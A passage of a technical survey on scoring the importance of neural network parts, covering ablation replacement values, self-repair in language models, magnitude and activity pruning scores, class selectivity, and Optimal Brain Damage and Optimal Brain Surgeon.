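Explanations need the sign of the change in loss, as Dhamdhere and colleagues argue. But helpful and harmful effects can cancel in both the signed and unsigned scores, because both average the loss over the inputs before taking the difference. A filter that helps on half the inputs and does equal harm on the other half therefore scores 0 on both.

### What to put in the part's place

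Suppose someone measures how much a heating system depends on its temperature sensor by replacing the sensor's signal with a constant 0°C. The system loses all information about the room's temperature, but it also runs the boiler at full power, as if the room were freezing. The resulting damage overstates how much the system depends on the sensor's information.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates the same two effects in neural networks. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage done by the replacement value, which may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the information in other parts and produce activations that never occurred in training. A measure of importance should capture deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

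The common replacement values differ in how they try to achieve this:

| Replacement | What the part outputs instead | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input | Later layers treat 0 as neutral |
| Mean | Its average over the inputs | The average is a harmless value, even if no real input produces it |
| Resampled | Its output on another input, drawn at random | Information about the other input will not clash with the rest of the network |
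| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input that lacks the crucial detail | Someone can construct suitable matches |
| Fitted | The constant that gives the lowest loss | The optimiser finds that constant, and the inputs represent the task |

Replacing a part's output with zero makes sense for a ReLU neuron that is usually off, but it is a poor choice for a part whose output is never near zero. To test whether a robot controller uses its memory, Dai and colleagues recommend replacing the memory's output with its average, partly because the network may rely on a constant offset from the memory, which zero would remove.

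A resampled value is one that the part does produce, but for a different input. Counterfactual replacement reduces this mismatch by keeping most of the input the same. In the sentence about Mary, John and the drink, researchers replace the names with random ones and leave every other word unchanged. This works well for sentences built from a template, but Li and Janson point out that researchers must design new matches for each task, and that some tasks may have no good match. The replacement value also still depends on the original input, so it may leave some useful information in place.

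They propose the fitted constant, which they call optimal ablation, and prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. Let g(a) be the average loss when the part always outputs the constant a. Zero and the mean are both values of a, so their losses can't be lower than the minimum of g. A resampled value changes from run to run but is independent of the current input, so its expected loss is an average of g(a) over the values it takes, which can't be lower than the minimum either. The constant that reaches the minimum carries no information about the input, so any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing.

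Li and Janson measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of naming the person who receives something. They removed attention heads and layers of neurons one at a time. The table shows two measures for each method. The first is the fitted constant's damage as a share of that method's damage, for the median part. The second is how closely the method's ranking of the parts agreed with the counterfactual ranking, where 1 means the same order.

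| Replacement | Fitted constant's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted | 100% | 0.907 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical part came from using zero as the replacement value. A bad replacement value changes the ranking of the parts as well as the size of their scores, so dividing all the scores by the same factor can't correct for it. The rank correlations are weaker evidence, because they treat the counterfactual ranking as the standard, and Li and Janson say that spoofing affects that ranking to some extent too.

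The fitted constant takes more computation. It has no formula, so it was fitted for each part by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The extra computation is useful when deciding which parts to delete. An engineer can usually build the constant into a bias, as with unit A in the four-unit example, so the fitted score is closer to the actual damage from deletion. For a quick comparison of parts, the mean is a reasonable substitute, but using zero requires a specific justification.

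### Early experiments on image units and attention heads

Overall accuracy can hide the damage that removing a unit does to particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed single units from the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet18 in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). One version of AlexNet sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Zeroing one of its units, which responded to beds, lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

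The two sets of figures are compatible because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test images, so a fall of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but removing any single unit in the plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

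Picking the worst of 365 classes for every unit is bound to produce some large drops by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class, so the classes affected are better evidence than the size of the drops. Removing the bed unit lowered accuracy on rooms with beds, and removing the waterfall unit also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs. Removing several units at once also suggested that classes depend on particular units. When the researchers deleted the units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points after five units and over 40 after ten, while deleting random units made a negligible difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units were important to most classes, some only to particular classes, and some to none.

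Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found even less damage in language models. They zeroed attention heads in a model that translates English into French and scored its translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight of the 96 heads in the part that reads the English sentence changed the score significantly when removed one at a time, and four of those removals improved it. The largest change was a loss of 0.53. About one of 96 tests at the 1% level would look significant by chance.

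They then removed all but the best head in a layer. For most layers, one head was enough, but in the last of the layers connecting the French output to the English input, the score fell by 13.56 points. In BERT, a model they tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, performance did not drop significantly for any layer. But removing several heads together can do harm even when removing any one of them does not, as with B and C in the four-unit example. When Michel and colleagues pruned across whole models, performance dropped sharply after they removed about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's.

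Those figures come from ranking the heads by a derivative-based score. Ranking them by the measured damage from removing each one gave worse results, even though derivatives only estimate that damage. Two likely reasons are that most of the single-head differences were too small to distinguish from noise, and that they were no longer accurate after the first deletion.

### Self-repair

A head may be dispensable because it does very little, or because later parts of the model make up for it when it is missing. In language models, this compensation, called self-repair, can happen within the same run, without any change to the weights.

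To detect it, researchers need to compare what a part adds in an ordinary run with what the model loses when the part is removed. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much of a token's logit comes straight from that layer's output. The layer's total effect is the change in the logit when researchers replace its output and let the later layers recompute theirs.

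In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that use it.

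When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later one often added more to the logit of the model's preferred answer than before, so they named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads. Some late layers of neurons that normally lower this logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. The model showed this effect even though it had been trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts. Dropout had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate.

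Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing with single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for a model with a billion parameters. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit was higher without the head than with it.

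Some heads in the last layer showed self-repair even when no attention or neuron layer came after them. What remains after that layer is a step called layer normalisation, which divides the running total by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number, and the other contributions grow. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head in this position

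change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 15. If removing the head shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other part of the model has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider the figure rough.

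The replacement value affects this too. On the tokens where one head had the largest direct effect, zeroing the head reduced the divisor every time, replacing it with its mean did so on 98.75% of them, and resampling did so on 90.66%. Zeroing another head could raise the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token.

### What a removal score leaves out

Self-repair can make a removal score wrong, depending on how the model compensates. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron normally responds by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda's formula counts this as a self-repair of 0.7, but the removal score is correct as a measure of the net 0.3 that the head and neuron normally add together. Now suppose instead that the neuron normally does nothing, and that a second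 head adds 0.7 only when the first is missing. The logit again falls by 0.3, but the first head contributed the full 1 in the ordinary run, so the removal score understates its role by 0.7.

Recent work suggests that cancellation is common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total in seven families of language model (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026). They measured the cosine similarity of the two contributions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In five of the seven families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, it averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. If two contributions have equal length, −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

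When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer could instead push in the direction of the missing contribution, especially early in the network. So a layer may cancel part of the previous layer's output in a normal run and replace part of it after a removal. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the reversal may come from a separate repair mechanism. GPT-2 gives some evidence that cancellation and repair are separate, since it shows self-repair but was one of the two model families without this cancellation between neighbouring layers.

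Like the removal score, the direct effect is therefore not a true measure of importance. It leaves out the effects a part has through later layers, and it counts output that the next layer may cancel. McGrath and colleagues found that the earliest layers had almost no direct effect, although removing them did great damage.

Self-repair matters less for finding the few most important heads than for judging the rest. Rushing and Nanda argue that a small number of heads matter so much more than the others that even a large reduction in their scores will usually leave them at the top. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be misranked, because a head that others compensate for strongly can score below one that contributes less but has no backup. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero as a replacement value, or holding the normalisation divisor fixed during the test. Fixing the divisor prevents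 the rest of the total from growing when a head is removed, but it doesn't prevent another head from compensating.

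## Scoring by size and by activity

Removal scores need a separate run over the data for every part. Size and activity scores don't, and they don't need derivatives either. Measuring the size of a weight doesn't require running the trained network, and one pass over the data gives the activity of every unit. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, timed the scoring of every parameter in a small digit classifier. Magnitude took 0.00006 seconds, and a score based on first derivatives took 0.088 seconds, more than 1,000 times as long.

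### Weights, filters and scale factors

There are three common measures of size:

- For a single weight w, the score is its magnitude, |w|.
- For a filter, it is a norm of all the filter's weights. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A filter with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 has an L1 norm of 0.9 and an L2 norm of about 0.59.
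- For a channel that passes through batch normalisation, it is the absolute value of a learned scale factor, γ.

Batch normalisation is a step in many image classifiers that puts each channel's values on a common scale. It subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies two learned numbers:

output = γ × (x − mean) / standard deviation + β

All three scores treat large numbers as a sign of large effects. But a connection contributes its weight times its input, so ranking by |w| assumes that the inputs are about equally large. It also assumes that later layers use the results about equally.

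In networks with batch normalisation, a filter's norm also has no influence on the size of its normalised output. If every weight in the filter doubles, the filter's output doubles, as do the mean and standard deviation used to normalise it, so the normalised output stays the same. The scale factor γ avoids this problem because |γ| is the standard deviation of the channel's output before the ReLU.

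However, |γ| leaves out β and the outgoing weights. Suppose one channel has γ = 1 and β = −5. Its values before the ReLU have mean −5 and standard deviation 1, so the ReLU turns nearly all of them into 0. A channel with γ = 0.3 and β = 0 gets a lower score, although it is active on about half of its inputs.

### Why weight decay helps

Weight decay penalizes squared weights by adding (λ/2)w² to the loss for each weight w, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of this penalty is λw, so training settles where the slope of the original loss is −λw and the two cancel.

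Deleting the weight moves it by −w. Multiplying that move by the slope gives a first estimate of the rise in the loss:

−w × (−λw) = λw²

At this point, ranking weights by magnitude gives the same order as ranking them by the estimated damage from deleting them. The estimate ignores curvature, but decay also shrinks the weights whose removal matters least. Suppose two weights don't interact, and the loss is 0.5 × (w − 1)² for the first and 0.0005 × (w − 1)² for the second. Without decay, both settle at 1, so they have the same magnitude even though deleting the first raises the loss 1,000 times as much. With decay of λ = 0.01, the first settles at 0.99 and the second at 0.09.

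This argument applies only when training has more or less settled.

### What magnitude pruning achieved

In a well-known 2015 demonstration, Han and colleagues repeatedly removed connections with weights close to zero. They reported a 13-fold reduction in VGG-16's parameters, according to *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016). That would leave about 11 million of the original 138 million.

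Magnitude can do better than scores that estimate the loss directly. Evci trained a small digit classifier and checked every 50 steps how much the loss would rise if 160 of the 200 weights in its first layer were set to zero. Choosing the weights by magnitude usually raised the loss least, and the results fluctuated less than those of the derivative scores.

The likely reason is that the weights interact. At any time, about 35% of the weights in that layer would have lowered the loss if removed alone. But when Evci chose the ten weights with the most favourable individual results, removing them together raised the loss later in training. The extra change in loss from removing two weights together is roughly the second derivative of the loss with respect to both, times the product of the two weights. That product is 0.01 for two weights of 0.1 and 1 for two weights of 1, so deleting small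 weights tends to keep the interactions small. The result comes from one layer of one small network, so it doesn't show that magnitude is generally better.

There is also some evidence that filter norms indicate importance. Of the attributes that Zhou and colleagues compared in AlexNet, only the L1 norm was positively correlated with the drop in overall accuracy when a unit was removed, and it was also positively correlated with the drop for the worst-affected class.

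### The largest weights

Successful pruning shows that a network can do without many of its small weights, but not that its largest weights are the most important. Chen and colleagues tested that second claim in July 2026 with three image classifiers, LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small pictures in 10 classes, and Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 pictures in 100 classes. They call each weight a "weight-level neuron", but their results are about single connections, not whole units.

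The first test measured the change in accuracy when each weight was set to zero on its own. The tenth of the weights that reduced accuracy most when zeroed and the largest tenth overlapped by at most about 25%, where chance would give about 10%. In an additional experiment with LeNet and charts of futures prices, the overlap was 42%.

These figures depend on ranking changes in accuracy that are mostly close to zero. The CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 pictures, so only 6,001 accuracies are possible. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a great many of them must tie, and which of the tied weights make the top tenth must depend on something other than importance.

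Ties alone could produce a low overlap. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, only 200 of them affect the measured accuracy, and all 200 are among the largest 1,000. The other 9,800 weights tie, so a list of the 1,000 most damaging weights has to include 800 of them picked at random. About 65 of those 800 will also be among the largest 1,000. The overlap is then about 265 out of 1,000, or 27%, even though every weight that affects the measured accuracy is large.

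Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these changes are close to noise in large networks, and they do not estimate how much the changes vary between runs. The overlap test is therefore weak evidence against magnitude. Measuring the loss, which can change by any amount, would separate many of the tied weights.

The overlaps for the lower tenths are harder to interpret. The published formula counts how many weights the two top groups gain in common at each step and divides by the size of a tenth. Since both groups eventually contain every weight, the ten results must average 100%. The ten published results for the futures charts average 13%, so they must come from a different calculation. The top tenth is unaffected, because the formula gives the ordinary overlap there.

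The second test changed a whole tenth of the weights together, which produces effects well above the noise. The table shows how many points of accuracy ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10:

| Change to the weights | Largest tenth | Second-largest tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 45.18 | 14.70 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| Subtract a constant | 38.39 | 17.01 | 1.43 | 7.41 |
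| Multiply | 74.38 | 5.10 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
| Divide | 79.33 | 3.89 | 1.51 | 3.33 |

Multiplying and dividing make the largest weights look more sensitive, because a 10% change moves a weight of 0.5 much further than a weight of 0.01. Adding and subtracting move every weight by the same amount, but the largest tenth of weights was still by far the most sensitive. In some other settings, changing small weights did more damage than changing medium-sized ones, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as an established effect.

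For the third test, they set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. Without the largest tenth, both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. The paper's abstract reports a drop of only 10 to 20 points from the baseline. After losing any other tenth, the networks recovered. Every tenth has the same number of weights, so the number removed can't explain this difference.

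Chen and colleagues divided the largest tenth of the weights into narrower bands. Removing a band around the top 0.1% did lasting damage to the ResNets, but the networks recovered almost fully from losing any of the other bands. A very large weight can therefore be hard to replace, but most of the weights in the largest tenth are replaceable if the rest of that tenth remains.

So a connection with one of the largest weights may not be important, but that is no reason to stop pruning by magnitude, which starts with the smallest weights.

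### Measuring activity

Size scores ignore the inputs, so they can't distinguish a unit that responds often from one that never does. Activity scores use the unit's outputs on a sample of data. There are four simple versions:

- The mean activation is the average output.
- The share of zeros is the number of outputs equal to 0 divided by the total number of outputs.
- The variance is the average squared distance of the output from its mean.
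- The product score multiplies the mean activation by the norm of the outgoing weights.

Hu and colleagues assume that a unit whose output is mostly zero contributes little to later layers. They call the share of a unit's outputs that are zero APoZ, for "average percentage of zeros", and remove the units where it is highest. For a filter, they count the output at every position in the image, so a filter with 14 × 14 positions has 196 outputs per image, or 9.8 million for 50,000 images. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an average of 93% of a filter's outputs were zero.

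They removed the units whose share of zero outputs was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average, retrained the network, and repeated the process. After six rounds on two layers of VGG-16, the network had 2.59 times fewer parameters, and its accuracy had risen from 68.36% to 70.44%. LeNet ended up with 3.85 times fewer parameters, and its accuracy fell from 99.31% to 99.26%.

These results show that the procedure works, but they are weaker evidence that the score itself helps. Hu and colleagues gave the trimmed VGG-16 extra training and compared it with an original that had none, so the extra training may explain the gain. They also didn't compare their choices with random deletion. In Asiaee's experiment on DeiT-Tiny, random deletion did as well as any other method after retraining.

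Removing 24 filters and 619 neurons from VGG-16 in the first round lowered accuracy by 4.27 points before retraining. Trimming four groups of layers together lowered the share of images with the right label among the network's top five guesses from 88.44% to 46.65%, also before retraining. Units that are usually inactive can therefore matter, at least in combination.

The choice of data mattered less. When Hu and colleagues used 50,000 training images instead of the validation images, more than 95% of the selected units were the same. But both sets contained the same kinds of images, so the result might not hold for a different task.

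### What each activity score misses

Four invented units show where these scores go wrong. Each has one outgoing weight and receives ten equally common inputs. Unit A outputs 10 on one input and 0 on the other nine. Unit B always outputs 5. Unit C outputs 0 on half the inputs and 8 on the rest, but its outgoing weight is only 0.01. Unit D outputs 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the rest.

| | A | B | C | D |
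|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mean activation | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of zeros | 90% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Variance | 9 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Mean activation × outgoing weight | 1 | 5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Average squared change in the next sum after replacing the unit with its mean | 9 | 0 | 0.0016 | 1 |

The last row measures how much the next layer loses when the unit no longer varies with the input. Unit A ranks first on this measure, but it has the lowest mean activation and the largest share of zeros, so pruning by either score would remove it first. Any unit that handles a rare case, such as the exception unit in Mozer and Smolensky's network, will rank too low on these scores.

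Mean activation and the product score both rank B first, although B's output is constant and a bias could replace it exactly. Variance correctly gives B a score of 0 but ranks C first, even though C's outgoing weights are close to zero and it barely affects the next layer. Evci describes both situations as ways for a unit to become "dead", meaning that a constant could replace it with almost no effect on the network.

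Multiplying activity by outgoing weight fixes the problem with C. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, use this kind of score to find neurons involved in refusing harmful requests. A neuron in these models has many outgoing weights, so they use the L2 norm:

score = |mean activation| × √(sum of the squared outgoing weights)

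They use the product because it captures both how strongly a neuron is active and how much it could influence the model's internal state. Rescaling a unit also leaves the product unchanged.

But neurons in these models can have negative outputs, which can cancel out positive ones when the mean is taken first. A neuron that outputs +3 half the time and −3 the other half has a mean of 0, so it scores 0 however large its outgoing weights are. Asiaee's product of the variance and the squared outgoing weights would give this neuron a score above 0 and would still give B a score of 0. Even that product measures only how much the unit changes the next layer's sums, and the change may have little effect on the final output.

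### Class selectivity

A high average doesn't show what a unit responds to. Researchers who want to explain a network often look for units that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean of the other classes)

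The highest class mean is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most. If a unit's highest class mean is 9, for dogs, and its average for all other classes is 1, its selectivity is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

A unit with high selectivity can carry less information than one with low selectivity. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a unit outputs 2 for five of them and 0 for the rest. Its selectivity is 0.38, but its output halves the number of possible classes, which is one bit of information. A unit that responds to exactly one of the ten classes has a selectivity of 1 but provides 0.47 bits on average.

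Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units were more important. They set single units to 0 in three networks and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's selectivity. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, removing selective units was no more damaging than removing others.

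The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. Using a measure of information about all the classes instead of the index gave similar results. Using zero as the replacement value is also less of a concern than usual, since Morcos and colleagues found that using the mean did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks.

They concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading, and that selectivity might even harm a network. How damage is measured matters, though, because an average over all classes can hide damage to one of them. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing selective units hurt overall accuracy less, but it hurt the worst-affected class more.

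Redundancy is another possible explanation, since a selective unit may have a duplicate. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that relying on single-unit removal could explain conflicting results in this area. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units in 2018, but found signs that selectivity was mildly beneficial when they removed several units together.

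Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training instead of removing units. This tests whether a network can learn to work without selective units, not whether an existing network uses the ones it has. In a follow-up, they found that networks with less selectivity were more robust to natural kinds of image corruption.

### Responding to a concept and being used for it

Class selectivity also misses units that respond to something several classes share. A unit that detects snow would be active for ski resorts, glaciers and mountains, so its selectivity for any one of them could be low. Morcos and colleagues note that they tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as snow.

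Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for such features in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They counted a unit as on at the 1% of image positions where its activation was highest. A separate program marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared in the images. The match between a unit and a concept was then

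positions with both / positions with either

They labelled each unit with the concept it matched best. One unit matched aeroplanes with a score of 9%, although nobody had labelled aeroplanes in the training images. This is a better match than it may seem, because the unit is on at only 1% of positions, which limits its score. If a concept covers 5% of positions, a unit that is on at 1% can't score above 20%, even if it responds to nothing else. The aeroplane unit's activation also separated aeroplanes from other objects in new pictures with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

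This shows that the unit responds to aeroplanes, but not that the network uses it to recognise anything. A unit could respond perfectly to aeroplanes and still have outgoing weights of 0. Finding out whether the network uses a unit requires changing the unit's activation and seeing what happens to the output.

Bau and colleagues set units in the last convolutional layer to 0 and measured how well the network distinguished each class from all the others, where chance is 50%. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

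| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The units were ranked on training images and the removals were tested on different images, so the drops in accuracy don't come only from picking the worst cases. The pattern also held for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The units that matched concepts most closely tended to be important for many classes.

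The network clearly uses these units to recognise ski resorts. Whether it uses them because they detect snow or trees is harder to establish, since the snow unit might also respond to other bright, smooth areas. There is some evidence that it does. When Bau and colleagues altered images very slightly to make the network label a ski resort as a bedroom, the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and those of units that matched beds, heads and sofas rose.

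The distinction is easier to test in a network that generates images, because the concept appears in the output. In a generator of kitchen scenes, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. But the generator often drew large windows when that unit was inactive, so other units could probably produce them too.

In a generator of church scenes, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. When they switched on 20 units that matched doors, doors appeared on buildings but almost never in the sky or on a tree. So the door units affect whether the generator draws a door, but the result also depends on what the other units are producing at that place.

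## Estimating the effect on the loss from derivatives

Size and activity scores don't take the loss into account, and removal scores need a separate run for every part. Scores based on derivatives avoid both problems. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every weight, and a Taylor expansion uses derivatives to predict how deleting a part would change the loss.

### One expansion, several scores

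A Taylor expansion predicts the value of a function at another point from its derivatives at the current one. Deleting a weight w moves it by −w. If gᵢ is the gradient entry for weight i, and hᵢⱼ is the Hessian entry for weights i and j, then deleting a set of weights has roughly this effect:

change in loss ≈ −Σ gᵢwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢwᵢ² + Σ hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

The first sum covers the slopes, the second covers the curvatures, and the third covers the interactions, counting each pair of deleted weights once. The full expansion also includes terms with third and higher derivatives, which all the scores in this family leave out.

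The first example network had two hidden units, A and B, with outgoing weights of 2.5 and 1. The first derivatives of the loss with respect to these weights were 4 and 2, the second derivatives were 8 and 2, and the mixed second derivative was 4. Deleting A's weight should therefore change the loss by −4 × 2.5 + ½ × 8 × 2.5² = 15, and deleting B's should change it by −2 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = −1. Deleting both adds an interaction term of 4 × 2.5 × 1 = 10, for a total change of 15 − 1 + 10 = 24. These predictions match the measured changes exactly because the loss is a quadratic function of the two weights. Using only the first derivative, the prediction for A would be −10, which has the wrong sign.

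The scores differ in which terms they keep:

| Score | Formula for one weight | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | g × w, squared or without its sign | The slope stays the same all the way from w to 0 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½hw² | The slope is zero, the curvature is constant and the deleted weights don't interact |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | w² / (2 × the weight's diagonal entry in H⁻¹) | The slope is zero, the curvature is constant and the other weights adjust to make up for the deletion |
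| Magnitude | w without its sign | The same as Optimal Brain Damage, and every weight has the same curvature |

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The table includes magnitude because ½hw² ranks weights by size alone when h is the same for all of them. Weight decay can also make magnitude a good guide to importance, because it ties the size of each weight to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

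### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues wanted to score weights using the loss instead of assuming that small weights are unimportant. They trained the network until it converged, which let them drop the first-derivative terms, and they ignored interactions between weights because the full Hessian was too large to compute. The estimated increase in loss from deleting a weight is then ½hw², where w is the weight's value and h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight.

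The curvature h costs about as much to compute as the gradient. Suppose a connection carries an activation x into a unit whose weighted sum is a. Then h is x² times the second derivative of the loss with respect to a, and a backward pass supplies that derivative for every unit. The score for one example is therefore

½ × (second derivative with respect to a) × (w × x)²

Optimal Brain Damage estimates a weight's importance from its size, the activity of the unit that feeds it, and the sensitivity of the loss to the unit that receives it. If one parameter controls several connections, Le Cun and colleagues add up the second derivatives for those connections.

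Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on their digit recogniser, which had 2,578 parameters. Deleting parameters in order of score raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion raised the loss so much that its results did not fit on the same graph. The sum of the individual scores predicted the loss well for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the prediction was too low, which they attribute to the neglected interactions and higher-order terms. With retraining, performance on both training and test data stayed almost the same until they had deleted about 1,500 parameters.

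They also used the scores to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 parameters. Charts of the scores showed that several large groups of parameters were expendable, so they removed the whole second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error became ten times as large on the training set and rose by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. A derivative score can only predict changes in the loss it is computed from, and here the squared error was a poor measure of how many digits the network misclassified.

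### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork kept the interactions. Every Hessian they examined had large off-diagonal entries, often comparable to the diagonal ones. They also changed the question from how much the loss rises when a weight disappears to how much it rises if the other weights make the best possible adjustment. For weight q, the answer is

score = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

and the adjustment to each weight j is

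change in w_j = −w_q × [H⁻¹]_jq / [H⁻¹]_qq

When j = q, the change is −w_q, so the formula deletes the weight and adjusts the others to compensate in one step. The number 1/[H⁻¹]_qq is the curvature along w_q when the other weights are free to move. It can't exceed the curvature with the other weights fixed, so this score is never higher than the one from Optimal Brain Damage. The two scores are equal if the weights don't interact.

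The network with four hidden units shows the difference. Its loss is 0 and every slope is 0, so both methods apply to its four output weights:

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Optimal Brain Damage correctly predicts the measured loss when each unit is set to 0 on its own, but it predicts a loss of 2.67 when B and C are deleted together, and the actual loss is 5.33. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes B or C first and doubles the other's weight, which brings the loss back to 0. A scores 0.33 here, instead of the 0 it scored after refitting, because this calculation doesn't adjust the bias.

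This Hessian has no inverse because B and C are exact duplicates. Hassibi and Stork deal with such cases by adding a small constant, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to the diagonal. They also found a way to build the inverse in one pass through the training data, but the inverse has as many entries as the Hessian, about 31 million for a network of 5,546 weights.

The clearest experiment in the Optimal Brain Surgeon paper used a network with nine weights that had learned XOR, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Pruning by magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight. After Optimal Brain Surgeon removed its weight and adjusted the others, the network still made no errors. After either of the other deletions, further training by gradient descent could not bring the error back to zero. In networks trained from other starting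 points, the two simpler methods sometimes removed the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

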